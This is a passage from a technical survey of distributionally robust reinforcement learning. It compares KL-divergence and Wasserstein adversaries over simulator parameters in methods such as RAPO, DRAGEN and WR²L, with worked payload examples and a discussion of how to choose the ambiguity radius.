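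Jiang and colleagues prove that the worst-case return never decreases between iterations, assuming that the worst settings of successive policies have similar returns. That assumption is doubtful when an update fixes one weakness and creates another. Their experiments support the selection rule better than the theory does. In the experiments, they replaced the single worst setting with the worst 10%, because poorly performing settings often lay far apart. They report that on six simulated robot tasks, the method generally improved both average and worst-case returns over domain randomization and a version of EPOpt.

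### A budget spread over time steps

A KL ball can also apply to the dynamics at each time step. Abdulsamad, Dorau and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertain Dynamics via Relative Entropy Trust-Regions*, start from a normal distribution over the parameters of the dynamics and let the adversary choose a different distribution $q_t$ at every step, subject to one total budget:

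$$\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_0)\le\rho.$$

The adversary can allocate the KL budget wherever it does the most damage. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst distributions for the current controller and improving the controller against them. A second KL limit restricts how much the controller can change. The worst distributions again have the exponential form, with the expected future cost in place of the negative return.

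For linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and quadratic costs, both steps have closed-form solutions, except that propagating the state requires one approximation. Nonlinear systems require repeated linearization around the current trajectory. If the adversary's weighting is too strong, the exponential of a quadratic cost grows faster than the tails of the normal distribution decay, so no worst distribution of this form exists. Abdulsamad and colleagues avoid this by moving towards the worst distribution in smaller KL steps until the budget is used up.

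They tested the method in simulation on a mass attached to a spring and damper, and on a small car. On the first system, the total budget of 750 over 75 steps averages 10 per step, enough to move the mean of one parameter by about 4.5 standard deviations at every step. The adversary used much of the budget in the first 20 steps. With nominal dynamics, the robust controller reached the target more slowly than an ordinary controller optimized under $p_0$. Under the adversary's disturbance, the ordinary controller overshot badly and the robust one hardly changed course. However, the researchers had computed this disturbance to be the worst for the ordinary controller, which made it an easier test for the robust controller than its own worst case.

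Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary that changes over time does not reflect errors in a model with constant parameters. For a robot with a fixed payload, such an adversary leads to the excess pessimism familiar from per-step ambiguity, although the shared budget limits it.

### Two adversaries in one algorithm

Kim and Sreenath's algorithm, RAPO, has one KL budget, $\rho$, for the weights of its ensemble of simulators and another, $\rho_{\text{step}}$, for the next-state distribution at each state and action. KL divergences add up along a trajectory, so a small per-step budget can allow a large total divergence. If the adversary uses all of $\rho_{\text{step}}$ at every step, the discounted total is $\rho_{\text{step}}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over an episode, twelve times the KL radius at which A and B switch order.

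One iteration of RAPO differs from the loop above in an important respect. The policy collects its episodes only in the nominal simulator. For each recorded state and action, the algorithm draws several possible next states from the weighted ensemble, and a neural network called the critic estimates the value $V$ of each one. With $m$ such next states, the training target is

$$r+\gamma\Big[-\frac1\eta\ln\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\eta V(s_i')}-\frac{\rho_{\text{step}}}{\eta}\Big],$$

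which is the KL dual again, with $\eta$ in the role of $\beta$. PPO updates the policy with these targets. Afterwards, the algorithm recomputes the ensemble weights by the exponential formula and bisection.

Finding $\eta$ separately for every state and action would be slow, so a second network, AdvNet, predicts it. The correct $\eta$ maximizes the expression in brackets, but the published rule trains AdvNet to minimize a loss that contains the whole target, plus a penalty when the divergence exceeds the budget. When $\eta$ is below its correct value, this loss pushes it further down. The algorithm also projects each prediction onto the budget by bisection. If the projection makes the divergence equal to the budget, it corrects the error, but then AdvNet provides little more than a starting guess.

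The ensemble weights are a more serious concern. The robust objective needs the full return of each simulator, but RAPO samples states and actions from the nominal episodes, advances every simulator by one step, and scores it by the average critic value of the resulting states. This takes far less computation than running whole episodes. Because the bisection adjusts $\beta$ to the overall scale of the scores, only their order and relative gaps matter, but one step may not be enough to estimate these. After one step, an arm holding a 5 kg box can be in nearly the same position as one holding a 4 kg box, even if the 5 kg box slips out of the gripper after 200 steps.

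The critic's input is the state but not the simulator that produced it, so its value estimate cannot account for the box still being heavy at the next step. Because all episodes come from the nominal simulator, its training data may also include few of the states that heavy boxes lead to. The paper's formal definition uses the value under each simulator's own dynamics, which the algorithm does not compute.

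### How well RAPO works

The main experiments use Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. Kim and Sreenath scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value. Factors between 0.8 and 1.2 were within the training range. With five training runs per method, they compared RAPO with PPO trained in the nominal simulator, PPO with domain randomization, EPOpt, and RARL, which trains a second agent to disturb the first.

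Inside the training range, RAPO's returns were close to those of nominal PPO. Outside it, PPO's returns collapsed, domain randomization's fell later, and RAPO's stayed highest. Kim and Sreenath report the same pattern on three other simulated walkers and runners. The parameters stayed constant within each episode, so these experiments test the ensemble adversary more directly than the per-step one.

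The ablations suggest that both adversaries help. Performance outside the range dropped when Kim and Sreenath fixed the ensemble weights at the prior or replaced AdvNet with a direct search for $\eta$, and it dropped most when they removed both adversaries. The AdvNet result is puzzling because the direct search solves the problem that AdvNet only approximates. Kim and Sreenath attribute the drop to the small number of search steps they could run. But bisection halves its error at every step, and the value barely depends on $\eta$ near the optimum, so there may be another cause, such as smoother targets.

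Normalized return on Walker2d rose with ensemble size, from 0.65 with 4 simulators to 0.70 with 8, 0.73 with 16 and 0.75 with 32. It varied by about 0.05 between training runs, so only the difference between the smallest and largest ensembles is clear. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the return rose from 0.50 to 0.62 with 16 simulators and then levelled off. A small ensemble misses bad settings just as a small batch does, and Kim and Sreenath prove that the resulting error in the robust value shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the ensemble size.

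In the last experiment, a simulated quadrotor carries a payload on a flexible cable and has to move the payload along a set curve. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The test outside this range used a 0.5 kg payload and a 1 m cable, and doubled the range of the random disturbances. Reweighting the training simulators cannot produce these settings, so the KL guarantee does not cover this test, and success depends on how well the policy extrapolates.

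| Method | Tracking error within the training range | Tracking error outside it | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO gave up almost no accuracy within the training range, and its error outside that range was about a third lower than the next best method's. The errors are averaged only over episodes without a crash, which probably makes the other methods look better than they are, because their most difficult episodes are excluded.

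The crash rates are harder to interpret. Kim and Sreenath say they come from 20 episodes, so every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but domain randomization's is 12% and EPOpt's is 16%. Even if RAPO completed all 20 episodes without crashing, its true crash rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, so comparing it with domain randomization's 12% requires many more flights.

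## Training against a Wasserstein ball by shifting simulator parameters

A Wasserstein adversary can give boxes weights that never occur under $p_0$, so the learner has to search the parameter space for bad settings instead of only reweighting the ones it has. Duality splits this search into a separate small problem for each nominal setting.

### A price per kilogram

Suppose the adversary may send the probability at each nominal setting $\xi$ to any permitted setting $\xi'$, at a cost of $c(\xi,\xi')$ per unit of probability, and the average cost must not exceed $\varepsilon$. Now replace this limit with a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost. Nothing then connects one nominal setting to another, so the adversary sends each $\xi$ to the $\xi'$ with the lowest sum of return and price. Maximizing over the price recovers the original limit:

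$$\min_{q:\,W_c(q,p_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}[J(\pi,\xi)]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_0}\Big[\min_{\xi'}\big(J(\pi,\xi')+\lambda\,c(\xi,\xi')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $W_c$ is the lowest average cost of turning $p_0$ into $q$. If $c$ is the distance in kilograms, the ball is a $W_1$ ball. For a $W_p$ ball, $c$ is the distance raised to the power $p$, and $\varepsilon^p$ replaces $\varepsilon$ on the right. Blanchet and Murthy proved a general version of this equality in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016). For a finite list of settings, the equality follows from linear programming duality.

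In the payload example, every worthwhile move ends at 5 kg. The adversary makes the moves that lower the return most per kilogram first.

| Move | Points A loses per kg | Points B loses per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg to 5 kg | 60 | 12 |
| 3 kg to 5 kg | 42.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 kg to 5 kg | 30 | 5 |
| 1 kg to 5 kg | 22.5 | 3.75 |

At $\varepsilon=0.2$ kg, the adversary can turn all the 4 kg boxes, which make up 20% of the load, into 5 kg boxes. A's average falls by $0.2\cdot60=12$ to 71, and B's by $0.2\cdot12=2.4$ to 70.5. Beyond that radius, the adversary has to make the 3 kg boxes heavier. If $x$ is the radius in excess of 0.2 kg, the two policies have the same average when $71-42.5x=70.5-7.5x$, which gives a total radius of about 0.214 kg. The adversary only makes boxes heavier, so the radius is also the increase in average weight. The engineer has to judge whether boxes could be about 210 g heavier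 on average than estimated, with the extra weight where it does the most damage.

The dual gives the same numbers. With $\lambda=50$, A's 4 kg boxes move to 5 kg, because a return of 10 plus a penalty of 50 is less than 70, and all the other boxes stay where they are. The expectation is then $0.1\cdot100+0.2\cdot100+0.4\cdot95+0.2\cdot60+0.1\cdot10=81$, and subtracting $50\cdot0.2$ leaves 71. As with $\beta$ under KL, any other $\lambda$ gives a lower bound, which is only 61 at $\lambda=30$. The best $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the worst average falls as the radius grows, which for A is 60 points per kilogram up to 0.2 kg.

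At the crossing, 5 kg boxes make up almost 31% of the load, compared with 23.5% under total variation. The Wasserstein adversary replaces 4 kg boxes rather than the lightest ones because 4 kg is closer to 5 kg. A earns only 70 on 4 kg boxes, so each replacement lowers its return by less, and the adversary needs more 5 kg boxes to do the same damage.

Now let the adversary use 6 kg boxes, which return 0 for A and 40 for B.

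| Radius $\varepsilon$ (kg) | Worst average of A, with or without 6 kg boxes | Worst average of B, up to 5 kg | Worst average of B, up to 6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| 0.2 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 69.3 |
| 0.264 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| 0.5 | 58.3 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| 2.0 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 47.9 |

At a radius of 0.2 kg, the adversary uses half its budget to turn all of B's 5 kg boxes into 6 kg boxes, which loses B 20 points per kilogram. It uses the other half to move a quarter of the 4 kg boxes to 6 kg, which loses B 16 points per kilogram. A's worst average does not change, since A has only ten points left to lose beyond 5 kg. The crossing rises to 0.264 kg, so allowing heavier boxes favours A, the policy that already fails with heavy boxes. An engineer who adds extreme settings to encourage caution may get the opposite result when comparing two finished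 policies.

### Training at a fixed price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the radius and keep the price fixed. They developed the method for supervised learning, where the adversary alters training examples such as images. With simulator parameters, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_0}\Big[\min_{\xi'}\big(J(\pi,\xi')+\lambda\,c(\xi,\xi')\big)\Big].$$

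The learner draws $\xi$ from $p_0$ and uses gradient descent from there to find a setting $\hat\xi$ where return plus the penalty for moving away from $\xi$ is low. It then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step at $\hat\xi$, treating $\hat\xi$ as a constant. Because the objective is an average over $p_0$, a small batch gives an unbiased estimate if the inner search succeeds. The batch doesn't need to contain a 5 kg box, as it did for the divergence adversary, because the search can increase a lighter box's mass to 5 kg.

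The inner search works reliably if the price curves upwards more strongly than the return can curve downwards. Suppose that between 4 and 5 kg A's return follows $70-30u-30u^2$, where $u$ is the added weight in kilograms, and let the cost be $u^2/2$. The adversary then minimizes

$$70-30u+\Big(\frac{\lambda}{2}-30\Big)u^2.$$

For $\lambda$ above 60, this is a parabola whose minimum is at $u=30/(\lambda-60)$. At $\lambda=120$, the box becomes half a kilogram heavier. For $\lambda$ at or below 60, the expression keeps falling, so the search ends at the edge of the permitted range.

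In general, let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\xi$ can change. If the cost is at least as strongly curved as half the squared distance and $\lambda>L$, the inner problem is strongly convex, so it has one minimum and gradient descent converges to it quickly. Sinha and colleagues prove that the outer training then converges, with the average squared gradient of the objective falling roughly as one over the square root of the number of updates. An inexact inner search adds an error that further updates cannot remove. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

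A high penalty on shifting the parameters means a weak adversary, so the guarantee covers only what Sinha and colleagues call "small to moderate" robustness. The guarantee also requires the return to vary smoothly with the parameters. They show that finding the worst input to a network with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth activations instead. Smooth activations in the policy do not help when the physics is abrupt. If a gripper holds 4.6 kg and drops 4.7 kg, the return may fall sharply between those weights, and no penalty makes the search convex. Random starting positions in the simulation make the fall somewhat more gradual, but it is still sensible to start the search from several parameter settings.

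Unsquared distance in kilograms does not satisfy the curvature condition. In the payload example, the adversary leaves A's 3 kg boxes unchanged while $\lambda$ is above 42.5 and moves them all to 5 kg once $\lambda$ falls below that, so the average distance moved jumps from 0.2 to 1 kg. A squared distance usually gives more gradual moves when the parameter is continuous, so it suits a gradient search better.

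A fixed penalty $\lambda$ also leads to different adversarial shifts for different policies. At $\lambda=50$, with distance measured in kilograms, the adversary shifts the parameter by 0.2 kg for A but not at all for B, because no shift lowers B's return by more than 12 points per kilogram. The objective is then 81 for A and 72.9 for B, although the two policies are almost level at a common radius of 0.2 kg. With a fixed $\lambda$, as with a fixed $\beta$ under KL, the effective radius also changes whenever the scale of the rewards changes.

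The designer can avoid this by adjusting the penalty $\lambda$ during training. The derivative of the dual with respect to $\lambda$ is the average transport cost of the current parameter shifts minus $\varepsilon$, so the learner should raise $\lambda$ slightly when that average exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lower it when the average is below $\varepsilon$. Even if $\lambda$ is fixed, the average transport cost is worth logging because it is the radius the policy is actually training against.

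### When the simulator has no gradients

Most physics engines return a trajectory and a reward but no derivative with respect to mass or friction. With one or two parameters, the simplest solution is a grid. The learner estimates $J$ at every grid point once per iteration, then searches the table for the best move from each sampled setting. Ten values per parameter give 100 settings for two parameters, which is manageable, but a million for six.

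Finite differences scale better. The simulator runs with each parameter set slightly above and below its current value, and the difference in return gives the slope. Four parameters therefore require eight settings per gradient step. With 20 episodes per setting and ten steps, the search for a single sampled $\xi$ takes 1,600 episodes, whereas EPOpt used 240 for a whole iteration. It is more realistic to take a few inner steps per policy update and continue each search where the last one stopped.

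One can also perturb all the parameters at once. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the zero-order estimate

$$\nabla_\xi J(\pi,\xi)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\zeta\,J(\pi,\xi+\zeta)\big],$$

where "zero-order" means that it needs only values of the return. They state it as an equality, but their proof drops the higher-order terms. The right-hand side is exactly the gradient of a smoothed return, averaged over settings near $\xi$. That may be an advantage with a slipping gripper, because the smoothed return has a slope even where the true one jumps.

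The formula is very noisy if applied literally. At 4 kg, where A earns 70, a perturbation of $\sigma=0.1$ kg gives single estimates with a standard deviation of about $70/0.1=700$ points per kilogram, although the slope itself is only some tens of points. Bringing the standard error down to 6 would take more than 13,000 samples. Nearly all this noise comes from the constant 70, which cancels if the simulator runs each perturbation in both directions:

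$$\frac{\zeta}{2\sigma^2}\big[J(\pi,\xi+\zeta)-J(\pi,\xi-\zeta)\big].$$

Both runs should use the same starting positions and random seeds. The parameters also need comparable scales, as they do for the distance itself.

The third option is to use past episodes to fit a regression model that predicts the return from $\xi$, then search the model instead of the simulator. The inner steps then take almost no computation, but the model becomes outdated as the policy changes, and the search may choose settings where the model's predictions are too low. With any of the options, the learner should run fresh episodes at the settings the search finds, to remove the bias from returns that were low by chance. Fresh episodes cannot reveal a worse setting that the search missed, so the reported worst average may still be too high.

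### DRAGEN: searching a learned space of environments

Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, built a complete training method, DRAGEN, on the fixed-penalty idea. Their environments are images and object shapes, which a short list of physical parameters can't describe. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each environment into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the environment from it. This vector, $z$, replaces $\xi$ and has 16 numbers for images and 128 for objects. The Wasserstein ball surrounds the encoded training environments, with distance measured between the vectors.

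Distance in such a space could easily be unrelated to the policy's cost. Two mugs that differ only in colour might lie far apart, and the adversary would then use its budget on colour. Ren and Majumdar therefore train a third network to predict the policy's cost from $z$, and limit the slope of this prediction to 0.04, so environments with very different predicted costs have to lie far apart. All three networks train together on a weighted sum of four losses: the error of the rebuilt environment, the error of the predicted cost, the deviation from the chosen slope limit, and the size of the vectors. Without the last term, the encoder could satisfy the slope limit by stretching the whole space.

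After training an initial policy, DRAGEN repeats the following loop 30 times:

1. Run the current policy in every environment in the dataset and record its cost.
2. Retrain the autoencoder and the cost predictor on these environments and costs.
3. Pick 64 environments (128 in the grasping task) and move each vector uphill on predicted cost minus $\lambda$ times distance.
4. Decode the moved vectors into new environments and add them to the dataset.
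5. Continue training the policy on the enlarged dataset.

In practice, step 3 does not enforce a radius. Ren and Majumdar found the number of uphill steps hard to tune, so they stop when the predicted cost has risen by a set share of its range, usually 20%. Because of the slope limit, each environment must move at least a minimum distance to achieve that rise, whereas a ball would impose a maximum. With unsquared distance, a strictly applied fixed penalty $\lambda$ would not move any environment once $\lambda$ exceeded the slope limit. The centre of the ball also shifts, because later rounds start partly from environments that earlier rounds made harder. The policy trains on the old and new environments together instead of on the worst distribution alone. DRAGEN is therefore better understood as adversarial data generation inspired by the Wasserstein objective than as a solver for it.

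In the first test, a policy had to swing up and balance a pendulum using a camera mounted on it, facing a backdrop image. In one version, the backdrop showed a coloured landmark. The researchers trained on 200 images and tested with the landmark closer to the centre, farther out, smaller or larger. On images like those in training, DRAGEN's normalized reward was 0.858, compared with 0.892 for a policy trained without generated images. On the four shifted sets, DRAGEN's reward was higher than that policy's by 0.05 to 0.07.

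In the other version, the backdrop was a handwritten digit. The policies were trained on one collection of digits and tested on another with more cursive shapes. The table shows the reported rewards, averaged over the seven digits.

| Training images | Mean normalized reward on the new digits |
|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 0.727 |
| Originals plus structured (Perlin) noise | 0.683 |
| Random moves in the learned space, without a cost predictor | 0.681 |
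| Originals only | 0.666 |
| DRAGEN without the slope limit | 0.662 |

Without the slope limit, DRAGEN did no better than training with no adversary. The learned distance was therefore at least as important as the search for bad environments. Setting the target increase too high also lowered the reward. For the digit 6, a target increase of 20% gave a reward of 0.842, but 40% gave 0.654 and 50% gave 0.514, both well below the 0.733 from training on the original images alone.

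In the second test, grasping, a simulated arm viewed an object from above and chose where to grip it. The researchers trained on 255 synthetic objects and held back 205 for testing. A success-or-failure score gave the search too little guidance, so they scored each object by the lowest friction coefficient at which the policy could still lift it. They then tested three of the ten policies trained by each method on a real Franka Panda arm, having each policy try to grasp 40 common objects. In this test, domain randomization means adding objects made of randomly joined shapes. EGAD is an existing collection of grasping objects, most of them unrealistic.

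| Training | Success on training objects | Success in one simulated test on new objects | Real grasps, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original objects only | 89.0% | 74.8% | 101 |
| Domain randomization | 86.6% | 81.4% | 108 |
| EGAD objects added | 87.5% | 83.1% | 109 |
| DRAGEN | 91.1% | 87.7% | 116 |

DRAGEN failed on 4 of the 120 real grasps and domain randomization on 12. Every policy failed on a wooden cube almost as wide as the gripper, which accounts for three of DRAGEN's four failures. These hardware results are encouraging, but the 120 grasps are not independent trials because the three policies all faced the same 40 objects. DRAGEN also performed best on the training objects, where a robust policy would normally do worse than a non-robust one. Ren and Majumdar suggest that the objects DRAGEN generates may form a better curriculum, which would explain part of the gain independently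 of robustness.

Neither method varied mass or friction in training, so the comparison does not show that a Wasserstein adversary beats randomizing them. DRAGEN took less time than domain randomization in this comparison, about 6 hours against 8, because joining random shapes was slow. For a designer with a short list of physical parameters, the cost predictor is the most useful part. The designer does not need an autoencoder, because the parameters already form a low-dimensional space in which every point is a valid simulator.

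### Wasserstein Robust RL moves a single parameter vector

Abdullah and colleagues do work with physical simulator parameters, but their method, WR²L, does not use a ball around a distribution of them. It starts from one reference setting $\xi_0$, and the adversary replaces it with one other setting $\xi$. The Wasserstein distance is between the next-state distributions under the two settings, averaged over states and actions:

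$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[W_2^2\big(P_\xi(\cdot|s,a),\,P_{\xi_0}(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

This is minimax training over a region around $\xi_0$ whose shape depends on the simulator. If the reference payload is 3 kg and the region extends 1 kg either way, the adversary runs every episode at 4 kg, where A earns 70 and B earns 72.

The left-hand side is hard to compute for every candidate $\xi$, so Abdullah and colleagues approximate it near $\xi_0$. It is zero at $\xi_0$ and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero too and the first term that remains is quadratic. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives at $\xi_0$, the constraint becomes

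$$\frac12(\xi-\xi_0)^\top H(\xi-\xi_0)\le\varepsilon,$$

which describes an ellipsoid. A parameter that strongly affects the next state gets a narrow range, and one with little effect gets a wide range. This takes care of the units of the parameters, though not of the state, where a metre and a radian still count the same. It can also mislead. A friction coefficient that matters only in the instant when a box starts to slip has little effect on the average next state, so the ellipsoid lets it vary widely.

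Let $g$ be the gradient of the return with respect to the parameters. If the return were linear, its lowest value in the ellipsoid would be where $g+\lambda H(\xi-\xi_0)=0$ and the constraint holds with equality. Solving for $\xi$ gives

$$\xi=\xi_0-\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

For example, take $H=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, $g=(2,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Then $H^{-1}g=(0.5,\,1)$ and $g^\top H^{-1}g=2$, so the square root is $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.707$ and the step is $-(0.354,\,0.707)$. This step satisfies the constraint with equality, since $\tfrac12(4\cdot0.125+0.5)=0.5=\varepsilon$. The adversary moves the first parameter only half as far as the second, even though the return is twice as sensitive to the first, because the next state is much more sensitive to the first as well.

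The actual return is not linear, so the algorithm moves only part of the way from its current setting towards this point, estimates $g$ again and repeats. Once the search settles on a bad setting, PPO improves the policy in the simulator at that setting, and the next round begins. If both heavier and lighter boxes lower the return, the search may move in one direction and miss a worse setting in the other.

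The gradient comes from the zero-order formula above. A similar formula gives the second derivatives. Writing $D(\xi)$ for the average squared distance in the constraint,

$$H\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\Big[D(\xi_0+\zeta)\Big(\frac{\zeta\zeta^\top}{\sigma^2}-I\Big)\Big].$$

The learner needs to compute $H$ only once, before training, because it depends on the reference simulator and not on the current policy. With fewer samples than parameters, the estimate of $H$ always has a negative eigenvalue, and the step can then fail or fall outside any sensible range. A deterministic simulator allows a safer estimate. The distance is then the squared difference between two next states, so $H$ is twice the average of $G^\top G$, where $G$ contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the parameters. The learner can estimate $G$ with finite differences,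 and the resulting $H$ cannot have negative eigenvalues.

Abdullah and colleagues average over states and actions that a random policy produces. A hopping robot that acts at random soon falls over, so these states may not resemble those of a robot that hops well. The ellipsoid could then be too wide or too narrow for the states that a good policy reaches.

They first tried letting the adversary alter a neural network model of the dynamics. On the cart-pole task, where a cart balances a pole, the adversary found models in which the pole's angle changed without any angular velocity. Altering a physics engine's parameters instead rules out such impossible dynamics, which is a good argument for working with simulator parameters in general.

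The experiments compared WR²L with PPO, TRPO, RARL and PR-MDP, a method that guards against disturbed actions, on simulated MuJoCo robots. They varied the pole length from 0.3 to 3 on the cart-pole task, and the torso density on Hopper and Walker2d. WR²L had the highest average returns over these ranges, although it gave up some performance for robustness on Hopper and Walker2d. When both torso density and ground friction varied, a larger $\varepsilon$ gave good returns over a wider range of conditions.

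The most demanding test sampled 1,000 simulators, changing all 11 listed parameters for Hopper and all 21 for HalfCheetah, a running robot. PPO's returns were mostly around 1,000 on Hopper and spread almost evenly on HalfCheetah. WR²L's returns were mostly around 3,000 on Hopper and 4,500 on HalfCheetah, even when its adversary had changed only density and friction in training. Letting the adversary change all the parameters improved the returns further.

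Abdullah and colleagues argue that gradient search handles many parameters better than sampling does, because a random sample rarely contains the worst combination. This is plausible, but they did not compare WR²L with domain randomization, and they left out EPOpt because they found no code for it. Their results show that training against bad settings works better than training at a single setting, but so does domain randomization. They did not test on hardware.

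### DR-PETS and balls around learned dynamics

*DR-PETS* (Jesawada, Acernese and colleagues, 2025) puts a Wasserstein ball around a distribution over learned dynamics models, not simulator settings. It builds on PETS, an algorithm that trains several neural networks to predict the next state and then plans by simulating action sequences in them. The centre of the ball gives equal probability to each of five such networks. The adversary can shift each network to a different transition model, and the size of the change counts towards the limit set by the ball's radius.

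To avoid searching for these models, Jesawada and colleagues assume that the ball is small enough for the return to be almost linear inside it. The same approximation works for simulator parameters. Suppose each setting $\xi$ moves by a small vector $v(\xi)$, with $\mathbb{E}[\|v\|^2]\le\varepsilon^2$. The average return then changes by about $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\xi J\cdot v]$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the worst value over a $W_2$ ball is approximately

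$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[J]-\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[\|\nabla_\xi J\|^2\big]}.$$

A small Wasserstein ball penalizes the slope of the return with respect to the simulator parameters, rather than its standard deviation between settings as a small chi-square ball does. Estimating the slopes from neighbouring payloads gives a root-mean-square slope of about 28.5 points per kilogram for A and 5.2 for B, so their worst-case returns should cross at a $W_2$ radius of roughly 0.43 kg. This estimate is rough because A's return bends sharply between 3 and 5 kg. But the formula needs no inner search, so it is a quick check to run before building one.

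DR-PETS adds a penalty of this kind to the planner's objective. Jesawada and colleagues trained the five networks on a 1 kg pendulum and on a cart-pole system with a 0.5 m pole, then tested the planners with pendulums of 0.5 to 1.5 kg and poles of 0.2 to 0.8 m. They describe the difference from PETS on the pendulum as marginal. With poles longer than 0.6 m, the performance of both planners fell sharply, but DR-PETS deteriorated more slowly. They say that the method certifies robustness, but this claim is too strong because the penalty is only a linear approximation. There is also no conversion from the ball's radius to pole length, so nobody can tell in advance which poles the ball covers.

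Wasserstein balls in this literature are usually placed around the nominal dynamics, and the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes Wasserstein robustness in these terms. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) places such a ball at every state and action and derives how the worst-case return changes with the policy. If the worst transition probabilities are unique and some stability conditions hold, the learner can hold those probabilities fixed and use the ordinary policy gradient, much as it holds $\hat\xi$ fixed above. If several are equally bad, the worst-case return may have no single gradient. These balls let the dynamics vary separately at each step, so they are needlessly pessimistic for a robot with a constant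 payload.

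## Choosing the radius

A ball around the nominal distribution can guard against both sampling error and changes in conditions. If $p_0$ comes from a small sample, its probabilities may be wrong by chance, and this error shrinks as the engineer measures more boxes or robots. Conditions may also change between measurement and deployment, for instance when the warehouse takes on a new customer, and weighing more of the old boxes doesn't account for that change. Statistical formulas can set a radius for sampling error, but a radius for changes in conditions depends on someone's judgment of what might happen.

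### Sampling error and the divergence ball

Suppose the engineer weighs $n=30$ boxes and finds exactly the nominal proportions: 3, 6, 12, 6 and 3 boxes of 1 to 5 kg. Ben-Tal and co-workers choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, such as 95%. For payloads sorted into $k$ bins and a large sample, $2n$ times the KL divergence between the true and observed proportions approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The containment rule is therefore

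$$\rho=\frac{\chi^2_{k-1,\,0.95}}{2n},$$

where the numerator is the value that such a variable stays below 95% of the time. With five bins, the radius is $9.49/60\approx0.158$.

A smaller radius is enough to bound one policy's average return. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, and separately Lam, showed that this bound needs only one degree of freedom, which gives $3.84/60\approx0.064$. The chi-square ball shows why. Its worst average is the mean minus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}}$, and the matching radius for that divergence is twice as large, $3.84/n$. Since $\sqrt{3.84}=1.96$, this is the mean minus 1.96 standard errors, the lower end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval. With five bins, the containment rule subtracts $\sqrt{9.49}\approx3.08$ standard errors instead.

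| Aim of the rule | KL radius | Worst average of A | Worst average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the true distribution | 0.158 | 65.7 | 69.9 |
| Bound one policy's average | 0.064 | 72.5 | 71.1 |

The ranking of A and B changes at a radius of about 0.083, so for the same thirty boxes the containment rule gives B and the one-degree rule gives A. If the proportions stayed the same, both rules would give B with fewer than about 23 boxes and A with more than about 57.

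Neither radius is designed for comparing two policies. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to bound both averages at once, uses the 97.5% quantile for each. This gives a radius of 0.084, which is almost exactly where the ranking changes, so it doesn't clearly favor either policy. The difference in returns is more informative. A's return minus B's is 25, 25, 20, −2 and −50 points for the five payloads, with an average of 10.1 and a standard deviation of 22.3. With thirty boxes, the standard error is 4.1, so A leads by about 2.5 standard errors. This is fairly good evidence for A if sampling error is the only concern and the goal is a high average return. The containment rule still selects B because it evaluates each policy under a different worst distribution and requires much more confidence than either bound needs.

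Training complicates the choice of radius because the optimizer searches through a huge number of policies and tends to find one that suits these particular thirty boxes. Duchi and co-workers proved that the one-degree rule still gives a valid interval for the best achievable average if the best policy is unique and some regularity conditions hold. According to Lam's analysis, a bound that holds for all policies at once needs a larger radius, which depends on how much the policies' returns differ from one another. The containment radius is always large enough, because a ball that contains the true distribution gives a valid bound for every policy.

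The sample size $n$ counts independently measured boxes or robots, so running more simulated episodes or collecting more trajectories from one robot does not increase it. The containment radius also depends on the number of bins. If the engineer records weights from 1 to 5 kg in steps of 100 g, there are 41 bins and the containment radius rises to 0.93 with the same thirty boxes, while the one-degree radius stays at 0.064. Both formulas are large-sample approximations, so they may be inaccurate with only three 5 kg boxes. There is also a 4% chance that thirty random boxes include none of 5 kg, in which case no KL ball of this kind contains the true distribution at any radius. These rules don't apply to a $p_0$ set by hand, because it has no $n$.

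### Sampling error and the Wasserstein ball

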